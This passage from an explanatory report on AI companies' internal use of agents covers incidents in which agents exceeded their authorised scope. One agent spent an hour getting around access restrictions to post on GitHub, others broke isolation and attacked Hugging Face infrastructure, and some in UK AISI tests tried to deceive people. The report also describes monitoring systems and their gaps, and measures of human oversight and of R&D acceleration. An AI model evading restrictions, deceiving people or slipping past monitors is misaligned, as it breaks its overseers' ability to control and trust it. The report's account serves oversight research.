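It explains little about the GitHub submission. The model had restrictions on outside access and got around them during internal use. Its instructions conflicted, since OpenAI told it to use Slack and the benchmark's instructions were to use GitHub. That conflict could explain why it tried to post on GitHub, but it doesn't excuse spending an hour looking for a way around the restrictions.

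The test conditions explain much more about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, and its chain-of-thought monitors weren't running on these tests. It later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym. But if a violation rate of one run in ten fell a hundredfold, there would still be ten violations in 10,000 runs. OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents isolated, but they got past that safeguard.

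UK AISI has the strongest case for blaming its test setup. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the model developers' security filters, and it had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the task. However, agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. The missing filters are also a better explanation for why nothing blocked the agents' actions than for why the agents tried to deceive people. UK AISI cannot yet say to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

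These conditions differ from a typical customer's, but training runs and security tests are a normal part of an AI company's work. A monitor that covers only customers and everyday coding misses settings where the company runs its most capable models with fewer limits.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI paused access to its long-running model, then restored it for limited internal use with a monitor that reads the whole run instead of judging actions one at a time. When OpenAI recreated a small set of past situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more violations, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. One missed violation was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on a machine, which timed out.

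After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

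In more of its training, OpenAI now also grades how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did, and rewards it for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. An agent trained this way might have a lower success rate on a test with impossible tasks, because it would stop where another agent would cheat.

Problems continued after these changes, and in late September OpenAI announced a wider pause on training, tests and tool use for its most capable models. Press Trust of India linked the pause to a training run in which an agent got past internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised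 scope in internal tests.

OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 18 November. By the end of October, the company was describing a system that monitored every reinforcement learning run, test and tool environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This suggests that at least some of the paused work had resumed. Diario TI reports OpenAI's claim that the system would have raised an alert more than 30 hours before the Hugging Face break-in. However, outside OpenAI's most advanced training, alerts reached the people responsible only during working hours, and they were switched off for internal use of Codex.

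Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company also paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the company added real-time monitoring, stronger sandboxes and stricter training controls. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a 5 November statement in which co-founder Sam McCandlish promised to announce further safety and security measures in the coming weeks. UK AISI is adding monitors that can block actions during a test, and its staff must now justify giving agents internet access.

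Both companies have promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that such evaluators test whether monitors cover every internal use of agents and would detect an agent acting against the company. Apollo Research, which made the proposal, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

The evaluators' independence is still in dispute. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the arrangement is voluntary and that the companies largely control what outsiders see. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. The two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they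 assess.

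## How can the remaining human share be measured?

The human share of a single project can be 5, 10, 75 or 100 percent, depending on what someone counts. Companies most readily quote the share of code that AI writes, which tends to make the human share look smallest.

### One project, four answers

Suppose the owners of the discussion website want a tool that detects groups of fake accounts liking the same post. An agent runs for nine hours and writes 950 of the tool's 1,000 lines. A programmer writes the other 50 and spends one hour on the project in total. She decides that the tool is worth building, defines what counts as suspicious, and chooses to have the tool flag accounts instead of blocking them. The agent decides that the tool should send warnings once a day. The programmer also approves the design, the code and the release.

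| What someone counts | Person | Agent | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Hours of work | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Decisions on direction | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Approvals | 3 | 0 | 100% |

All four numbers are correct, but each can change for reasons that have nothing to do with how much the agent needs her.

Lines of code are the easiest to count. According to Anthropic, Claude's share of the code merged at the company rose from low single digits before February 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. At Google, the AI share reached 75 percent in April 2026, compared with 50 percent of new code in an earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, cited by Chan and colleagues. Merged code and new code aren't quite the same, so the gap between the companies is hard to judge.

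If the agent had written the same tool in 1,900 lines, the human share would have fallen from 5 percent to 2.6 percent, although the programmer did the same work. It is also unclear who wrote a line that the agent drafted and she corrected. According to a guess in a post on Redwood Research's blog, engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value.

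The human share of hours depends on how fast the agent is. If a person works for one hour and an agent for nine, the human share is 10 percent. If a new model did the agent's work in three hours, the human share would rise to 25 percent. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents' working hours at Anthropic passed those of employees in March 2026. By August, there were six hours of interactive agent work for every human hour, which put the human share at 14 percent. If those six hours include the 80 percent of session time that agents spent waiting for a person, the agents were active for 1.2 hours, and the human share was 45 percent.

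An intervention rate is the percentage of tasks in which a person intervened, not the share of the work that person did. If the programmer corrected the agent once, the rate is 100 percent because the project counted as one task. If the company had logged the project as nine one-hour tasks, the same correction would give a rate of 11 percent. The rate also falls when people stop watching the agents, as may have happened at OpenAI when researchers began running many at once.

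Counting decisions comes closest to measuring what people mean by judgment, but someone has to choose which decisions to count. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, people made most of the planning decisions but few of the execution decisions. If there were four execution decisions for every planning decision, people would have made only 30 percent of all decisions. Counting also gives the decision to build the tool the same weight as the decision to send warnings once a day. And if the programmer accepts the agent's recommendation after a few seconds, the log will probably record the decision as hers.

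The approval share stays at 100 percent as long as company rules require a person to approve everything, whether or not she reads it.

Automation levels avoid some of these problems because a rater considers the whole arrangement between the person and the agent. The tool as a whole would probably be at AL4, since the agent did most of the work from a high-level request. But the programmer did one of the project's tasks, defining suspicious behaviour, with little help from the agent. Averaging the levels would hide such differences between tasks. A project with half its tasks at AL1 and half at AL5 has the same average as one entirely at AL3, even though half the tasks in the first project have little or no human involvement.

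### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

Rating a company's work task by task requires a list of the tasks. The US government's O\*NET catalogue is too vague for this. Its closest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first task listed for that job, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", could describe almost everything an AI company does.

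Epoch AI therefore wrote its own list of over sixty tasks, based on earlier research and brainstorming. It groups them into six phases of the research cycle, each with inputs and outputs. The fourth phase, "Run", might start with a finished benchmark and its supporting software, and end with a set of results. It has three parts: monitoring training and evaluation runs, keeping large computing clusters working, and keeping the models that customers use available. Each part contains tasks such as catching a problem in a training run as it develops.

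Epoch AI split a task on its list in two if AI might automate the two parts at very different times. It split tasks especially finely where the work involves "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training method. If the list had a single entry for scaling up a training method, an agent excellent at launching runs could earn a high rating for it while people still decided which runs to launch.

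With such a list, a company could survey its researchers about each task or sort its agents' logs by task. Epoch AI's ratings are its staff's opinions about what AI systems can currently automate, so they don't measure how any particular company works.

The list also describes research as people do it. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise the key findings, which agents might not need if they can share results in another way. A rater assessing a fully automated laboratory might mark this task as not automated because nobody wrote the memo, when the task was no longer needed. Agents might also do new kinds of work that the list doesn't contain.

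### How Anthropic's Automation Index works

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, applies Epoch AI's scale to the company's own work. The post's other two measurements are how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its computing power.

The first step is to find out what work people and agents did. Mint reports that Anthropic used internal records, including Slack messages and other documents, and then had its own models rate the work from AL0 to AL5. For example, if a researcher asked Claude why a training run had slowed down, let it investigate and approved the fix, the work would fit AL4. If she told Claude which logs to compare at each step and interpreted the results herself, it would fit AL3. The last step is to combine the ratings into shares of the company's AI research and development.

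Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that 26 percent of the work was at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured, so more than 64 percent of the work was at AL3.

The index counts work by how people and Claude share it, so it doesn't directly measure the human share. The 26 percent doesn't mean people did the other 74 percent, because Claude also does much of the work at AL3.

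The share at AL4 can also grow faster than Claude's abilities. If most tasks were just below the boundary between AL3 and AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved many of them across it by August. The boundary is also hard to place. In an index of 60 equally weighted tasks with 16 at AL4, the share would be 27 percent. If raters could reasonably move six tasks in either direction, the share could be anywhere from 17 to 37 percent. Even 17 percent would be a large increase from under 1 percent, provided the raters used the same standard in both months.

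Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. Claude might rate its own work too generously, or accept an agent's confident summary of a task that would have failed without a person's help. Human raters could check this by rating a random sample of the same records without seeing Claude's answers.

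Checking Claude's ratings against human ratings would require comparing individual ratings as well as the totals. Suppose Claude puts 26 of 100 pieces of work at AL4. The human raters agree about 18 of them and put seven others at AL4, so their total is 25. The totals nearly match, but the raters disagree with Claude about 15 pieces of work. If those disagreements were concentrated in one kind of work, such as experiment design, the index could be badly wrong about that kind of work.

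Agents' work leaves extensive logs, but a director may choose next quarter's projects in a conversation that nobody writes down. If the index includes few such decisions, it will exaggerate how much of the company's work Claude leads.

### How should tasks count towards the total?

To turn ratings of separate tasks into a share of a company's work, someone has to decide how much each task counts. This choice can affect the result more than the ratings do.

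Suppose a team used to spend 100 hours on a project, 50 on coding and 50 on everything else. Agents now do the coding, and people spend five hours directing and checking it, while the other work still takes 50 hours. The automated part is 50 percent of the project when measured by the hours the work used to take, but 9 percent (5 of 55) when measured by the hours people spend now.

The team may also do more coding because it has become so cheap. If it does four times as much, people spend 20 hours on it, and the same amount of coding would have taken 200 hours without AI. That allows a third way of weighting, by how long today's work would take people to do themselves:

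| How the team weights its tasks | Automated share, same amount of coding | Automated share, four times as much coding |
|---|---|---|
| Hours the old work took | 50% | 50% |
| Hours people spend now | 9% | 29% |
| Hours today's work would take without AI | 50% | 80% |

Weighting by the old hours makes months easy to compare, because only the ratings can change. But the old mix of work gradually becomes irrelevant as the team stops doing some tasks and starts doing others.

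Weighting tasks by current human hours helps show where people are still needed. But it is a strange measure of automation, because a task counts for less as it becomes more automated. If coding needed no human time, its weight would be zero.

The third method counts in full everything agents produce, including work that nobody would have paid a person to do. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog calls "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure because AI changes what work a company does. That seems too harsh. A single percentage can't show how much of the share's growth came from new work, but a company could show this by publishing the share under two sets of weights.

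Neither Mint nor Raj reports the weights behind the 26 percent. If the weights are the hours the company used to spend on each kind of work, Claude would now lead about a quarter of what the company used to do. If they are based on today's work, much of the 26 percent could be extra experiments and tools that became worthwhile only because they now take little effort.

None of these methods weights tasks by how much depends on them. By Amdahl's law, the team in the example can finish at most twice as many projects, however fast the coding gets, because the other 50 hours of work remain.

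Chan and colleagues describe an extreme case in which AI has automated most research tasks but still depends on people for one, such as setting the overall direction. Progress might then be only slightly faster than before. If AI took over that task too, progress could speed up dramatically, but the automated share of a list of 60 equally weighted tasks would rise by less than two percentage points.

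### The oversight gap

People may formally make most of the important decisions while understanding less and less about them. Chan and colleagues try to measure this with the oversight gap. They distinguish the oversight people need and the oversight they achieve from oversight capacity, which includes expertise, available time and monitoring tools. A company can have plenty of capacity and not use it, for example to save money.

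Suppose agents produce ten analyses of experiments a week, and each needs an hour of careful review. The researchers have ten hours available but spend only eight, which leaves a gap of two hours. A year later, the agents produce 40 analyses a week. They make fewer mistakes, so each analysis needs only half an hour of review, but that still adds up to 20 hours. If the researchers still spend eight hours, the gap grows to 12 hours, and most of the necessary review doesn't happen even though the agents have become more reliable.

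Real oversight is harder to measure, because an hour spent by someone who doesn't understand the analysis adds very little of it. Chan and colleagues therefore propose 14 metrics and recommend using them together. Four are especially relevant to what people still do.

One measure is how researchers spend their time. Software would use AI to sort the activity on a researcher's screen into categories such as writing code, designing experiments, directing agents and reviewing their output. This would reveal a shift from writing code to reviewing it, even if total hours stayed the same. Business Today gives a rough example from Anthropic, where setting up, directing and supervising AI systems grew from 10 percent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. But the software can't record the time someone spends thinking about a problem on a walk, and many employees would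 dislike having their screens tracked.

Another measure is how much AI contributes to high-stakes decisions, such as launching a large training run, dividing computing power between teams or releasing a model. When signing off on a decision, the people responsible would report in a short survey whether AI suggested the options, analysed the data, wrote the memo or made a recommendation that they adopted without much change. This addresses the problem of crediting a programmer with a choice that the agent made and the programmer only accepted. But the answers would be subjective, and researchers might play down AI's role to protect their reputations.

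A permission list is a simpler measure. A company would write down which actions agents may take, such as changing production code or opening sensitive data, and what human approval each action needs. It already has to make these choices when it sets up its agents. The list would show where people have given up the right to decide, but not whether they use that right where they have kept it. A required approval may be a formality, and managers may grant exceptions easily.

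The fourth metric, a retrospective on how well oversight worked, comes closest to measuring the gap itself. The company would randomly sample agents' work, including code changes, data analyses and logs of how agents monitored training runs. For each piece of work, it would record who reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, what defects people later found, how serious they were and how long they took to find. If defects became more common while people reviewed the work as carefully as before, the work would need more oversight than it used to.

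Chan and colleagues consider this the hardest of the four for a company to collect. A bug in a program is fairly easy to define, but experts can disagree about whether a choice in a scientific paper was a mistake, and they may notice the problem only years later. As with reverts, a company that looked less carefully would find fewer defects.

### A small set of measures

Three measures together would give a good but incomplete estimate of how much human judgment the work still needs: a record of the main decisions, the human time spent on each accepted result, and a comparison with agents working alone.

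The record would cover only choices of goal, method and standard that someone would be unhappy to discover later. For each one, it would show what the agent recommended, what the person chose and whether she changed anything. It would also include choices the agent made without asking. In the project to detect fake accounts, the agent's decision to send warnings once a day belongs in the record even if the programmer never thought about it.

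The company would divide human time into work before, during and after the run. The programmer's hour might consist of 20 minutes to write the request, 10 to correct the agent and 30 to review the result. Time spent on failed attempts should count too. If she spent another hour on an agent whose work she threw away, the accepted tool took two hours of her time.

Neither measure shows whether her judgment made a difference. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing AI systems alone with teams of people and AI on the same tasks, and a company could do this with its real work. Suppose it has 100 projects of this size. In a random half, the programmer corrects the agent and reviews its work as usual. In the other half, she writes the request and the agent does the rest alone. Experts then judge all the results without knowing which half each came from.

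If experts accept 80 percent of the supervised results and 45 percent of the unsupervised ones, the supervisor's corrections and review raised the acceptance rate by 35 points. With 50 projects in each group, the margin of error is about 18 points, so the benefit is real but its size is uncertain. If the two rates were nearly equal, the agents would not need her during or after the run on this kind of project, at least by a standard that experts can check immediately. They would still need her to make the request.

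The company would have to keep looking for defects for some months, because subtle faults might not appear at first. It also couldn't run such a trial on its largest decisions. It chooses the goals for its next model only once, and leaving that choice to an agent half the time would be reckless. It would have to rely on the record for those decisions.

### Who could check the numbers?

Companies would collect nearly all of this information themselves, and they have reasons to distort it. Chan and colleagues worry that a company might understate automation for fear of government intervention. A company might also overstate it to impress investors, and ETV Bharat notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public.

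In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way they were framed. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. A survey about high-stakes decisions could easily have the same faults, so an evaluator should compare the answers with records from when the decisions were made.

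Anthropic has promised embedded evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They would monitor safety practices and measurements such as the Automation Index. An evaluator with that access could draw the sample of records, have people rate it again and try different weights.

Outsiders would still have to trust the evaluator. In METR's October assessment of Anthropic, for example, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose the removals and say whether the findings depended on the missing information. In the November statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details would have shown other companies how to go faster, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace.

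That objection is weaker for the measures proposed here. A competitor could learn very little about how to train a model from the number of hours a person spends on each accepted result. It could learn more from a record of high-stakes decisions, and Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect such information confidentially and publish only totals for the whole industry. For both measures, the evaluator should choose which projects to examine, because a company could leave out those where people had stopped paying attention.

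## Does AI now run the development loop inside an AI company?

At Anthropic, people still direct the development loop. METR found that AI was speeding up research there mainly as an assistant, and estimated that the company's rate of improvement in October 2026 was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic says one conclusion is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

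METR investigated because a company whose AI greatly sped up the next round of AI development could suddenly gain extreme and dangerous capabilities. Outsiders might not notice for months, since AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them.

### What METR could examine

METR's team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the team's size as about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores, training data, headcount, staff surveys and the company's spending on running agents. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free model usage, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

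The scores covered unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's own scores.

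Even the full report of about 100 pages, without Anthropic's redactions, might not answer the question. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together.

### From model scores to a rate of progress

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

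That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would leave almost nothing to explain, to 2.9, depending on what is assumed about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks varies. Most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier figures were too low, the 1.9 estimate would be too high, because a low starting rate exaggerates any later increase.

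A single jump could also look like a faster trend. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform*, a page of comments on the forum LessWrong, and gives the new rate as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If the underlying rate had stayed at 15 and one unusually good model had added 14 points, Anthropic would still have gained 29 points that year, but it would gain only 15 the next.

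Claude Mythos Preview is the obvious candidate for such a jump. The scores of unreleased models kept rising quickly after Mythos, which makes it less likely that Mythos was a one-off and the underlying rate stayed the same, as one could argue from public models alone. dprkay thinks scores jumped at Mythos and then grew faster than before, at 1.63 times the earlier rate in dprkay's fit.

But two of the unreleased models may not be independent evidence of a faster trend. dprkay notices that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share dates with public models, and guesses that they are versions of the same underlying models.

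METR allows for much of this in its conclusion. Its researchers disagreed among themselves, and its plausible range of 1.3 to 3 is wider than the interval from the scores alone. The conclusion also applies only to well-specified tasks, because AECI mostly measures work that a program can check.

### Why METR credits AI

METR is confident that the faster trend wasn't caused by faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. Anthropic had been adding compute for years, and the old trend already included that steady growth, so compute could explain the change only if its growth had sped up enough. METR ruled this out using compute figures for many parts of the training process, but the public can't check those figures.

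As a made-up example, suppose growth in compute supplied 7 of the old trend's 15 points a year, and better algorithms, data and training methods supplied the other 8. If compute still supplies 7 of today's 29 points, those other improvements must supply 22, nearly three times as many as before. Something made Anthropic's researchers much more productive or gave them far more resources.

That still doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration, because Anthropic could also have hired more people, used more computing power for experiments, or found an unusually good new training method. METR had data on headcount and on which staff made which advances, which should help separate these causes. It judged that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share of the acceleration then grew to perhaps 80 percent.

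The 80 percent figure is METR's judgment, and METR describes it as very uncertain. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the figure. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

If AI did cause 80 percent of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it added 72 percent to Anthropic's old pace, and everything else added 18 percent. AI alone would have brought Anthropic to about 1.7 times its old pace.

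### How progress can nearly double while people direct the work

A researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. With AI, they try far more ideas. This can speed up research a lot without AI choosing anything.

Suppose a researcher spends half a day choosing an idea and interpreting the result, and a day and a half implementing the idea. She can test ten ideas in 20 working days. If AI cuts the implementation to a tenth of a day, she can test 33 in the same time while still choosing every idea and interpreting every result herself.

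Her company won't improve its models 3.3 times as fast, partly because experiments need computing power as well as her time. Cotra, who took no part in METR's investigation and hasn't seen the unredacted report, sets out a simple model of this. She treats capabilities as the product of training compute and better methods, and she assumes that researchers' work and computing power for experiments are about equally important for finding those methods. The first two steps of her argument amount to this formula:

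A = c + (1 − c)√u

Here A is the overall acceleration, c is the share of the old progress that came from training compute, and u is how many times faster researchers work. The square root appears because the researchers speed up but their supply of computing power for experiments doesn't. With u at 3.3 and c between a third and a half, A is only 1.4 to 1.5.

The formula also works in reverse. The table uses the same range for c and assumes that AI caused all the acceleration:

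| Overall acceleration | How many times faster researchers must work |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 5.5 to 7.8 |
| 3 | 16 to 25 |

Cotra adds that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers have to speed up further to keep the new pace. She roughly estimates that doubling the pace of progress would require them to work about ten times faster. She means this strictly, as if every researcher experienced ten days for each day that passed outside and could read, talk and think ten times faster.

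She notes that this agrees surprisingly well with what Anthropic's staff say. In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, the average was about half that. But METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. The table also shows that any speedup from about 2 to 25 times would fit METR's range for the overall acceleration, so almost any answer from staff would have seemed to agree.

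The staff may also have answered a looser question than the one in Cotra's model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* made this objection to an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Strictly, that claim means AI helps Anthropic as much as if its technical employees, without AI, did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings. Redwood Research thought a gain of that size very unlikely. People asked in a poll how much faster they work probably think of the tasks where AI helps most.

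By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up is also possible only if the work that AI doesn't speed up used to take at most a tenth of researchers' time. The researcher in the example spent a quarter of her time choosing ideas and interpreting results, so she could become at most four times faster if AI sped up only the rest of her work. Either AI also helps with those decisions, as some of OpenAI's researchers have described, or the true speed-up is well below ten and other causes explain more of the acceleration.

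Testing many ideas can also partly replace good judgment. If one idea in ten works, a researcher who can test all ten doesn't need to know in advance which one it is. This helps only with ideas that are quick to test. A decision about how to use months of training compute still depends on someone's good judgment.

### Anthropic's own statements in 2026

Anthropic's estimates of the effect of AI on its research rose during the year, and METR repeatedly found gaps in the company's case. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined the February risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR didn't think the report adequately supported its conclusion. The report relied on a weak staff survey and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, which is roughly the situation METR described in its November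 findings.

In August, Anthropic's next risk report said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) adds that the company had become less confident in this judgment because its models were reaching the top scores on its most concrete tests.

According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version, which METR read, was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the same report that one of the main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

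The number two matters because Anthropic uses it in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets the relevant threshold when overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

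In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document released with the model, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Infobae reports that the Haiku 5.5 card put the figure at 1.7, and explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

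METR's November result conflicts with these statements less than it seems to. At METR's central estimates, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, less than a doubling. "At least 1.5" is also consistent with 1.9. Most of the difference comes from newer data and from how much of the acceleration each estimate attributes to AI.

Anthropic's own threshold requires a doubling of overall progress and only a plausible link to AI, so AI doesn't have to account for the full doubling. Cotra concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, but that is a strong conclusion to draw from an estimate of 1.9 that could easily be 1.4.

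METR notes that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025, the baseline for the comparison, may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look like a bigger speedup than it was.

### OpenAI's intern and its automated researcher

The automated "research intern" that OpenAI announced in September matches METR's findings at Anthropic in that it accelerates research but doesn't run the development loop. OpenAI defines it as working under human direction, and people still set the research priorities.

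OpenAI's next, more ambitious goal is to build an AI researcher by March 2028 that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment", according to The Indian Express. This description leaves open who would choose the problems. The system could run thousands of experiments on questions that people had picked, or it could decide for itself what to study.

METR investigated only Anthropic, so OpenAI's account of its own progress has had no comparable outside check. OpenAI's agents have a low success rate on longer tasks without help, which suggests that they are still far from running the development loop.

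### A different explanation for the speed-up

In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic may have sped up because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which this method trains to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup in 2024, but had a similar one in late 2025.

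Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. If coding agents can double the pace of research, OpenAI, which also uses them heavily, should have sped up a second time. But nostalgebraist sees no second increase in the overall trend.

Epoch AI provides some support for this view. It found that reasoning models made a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, although several other curves fit the data well too. The view is also compatible with METR's finding about compute, because a new training method can speed up progress even if total training compute grows no faster.

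METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI were important in late 2025. It disagrees about what has kept progress fast since then, which it thinks is mostly AI, but the evidence that might show this is redacted. A new method could have started the acceleration, and AI could be sustaining it, as researchers use agents to build the many training environments that reinforcement learning needs.

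OpenAI's public scores show no second speed-up, which is the best public evidence against METR's attribution. But those scores exclude unreleased models, which were important for detecting the lasting change at Anthropic. An investigation of OpenAI with similar access to its unreleased models could show whether they had also begun to improve faster.

### Will the loop close in 2027?

thezvi thinks it might. A simple extrapolation of METR's results, he writes, puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. This means AI that designs and builds its own successor without people. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates Anthropic's internal data and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. That is only a few months before OpenAI's target.

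There is some reason to take this seriously, because people who expected slow change have recently had to revise their forecasts more than people who expected fast change. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, thezvi notes, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's team also initially thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute.

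But Todd extrapolates from the Automation Index, which could show Claude leading all of the work while people still supervised it. There is not yet a trend to extrapolate for the last step, from leading the work to doing it without people.

Cotra's argument depends more on feedback, in which better AI speeds up research and so produces better AI sooner. If this keeps compounding, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cunningham and colleagues argued in September 2026 that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

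The difference depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than research gets harder. Suppose each new generation of models doubles a company's research speed, while each improvement takes 1.5 times as much work as the last. If one generation took six months, the next three would take about 4.5, 3.4 and 2.5 months. If each generation instead made research 50% faster, while each improvement took twice as much work as the last, the two generations after the six-month one would take about 8 and 11 months.

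A company's growth can hide weak feedback. In the second case, if hiring and extra computing power multiplied the work by a further 1.4 each generation, the total would grow by a factor of 2.1, slightly more than the improvements required. Progress would keep speeding up slightly, but only while the company kept growing that quickly.

METR's result fits either case, because a pace 1.9 times the old one shows that Anthropic sped up but not whether it will keep speeding up. METR also lists signs that some growth rates have recently risen further, which would be evidence for strong feedback. The Slack polls, in which the reported speed-up doubled within a few months, would also be evidence for it if they were reliable. nostalgebraist describes Anthropic's progress after the change as roughly a straight line, which would be evidence against it.

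Critics of capability indices also object that an index built from checkable tasks provides little evidence about the abilities AI would need to run the loop, such as recognising that a line of research has failed. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work supports this objection. METR accepts that its reliance on AECI could lead it to overestimate the acceleration. It warns that it could also underestimate it, because AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

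METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, because its understanding changed several times during the investigation. That list doesn't include people's time. Suppose choosing directions and judging results used to take 5 percent of researchers' time, and AI made everything else instantaneous. Researchers could then work at most 20 times as fast, and by Cotra's formula, progress could be at most about 2.7 to 3.3 times as fast. To go beyond that, Anthropic would need much more computing power or would have to let AI make some of those decisions.
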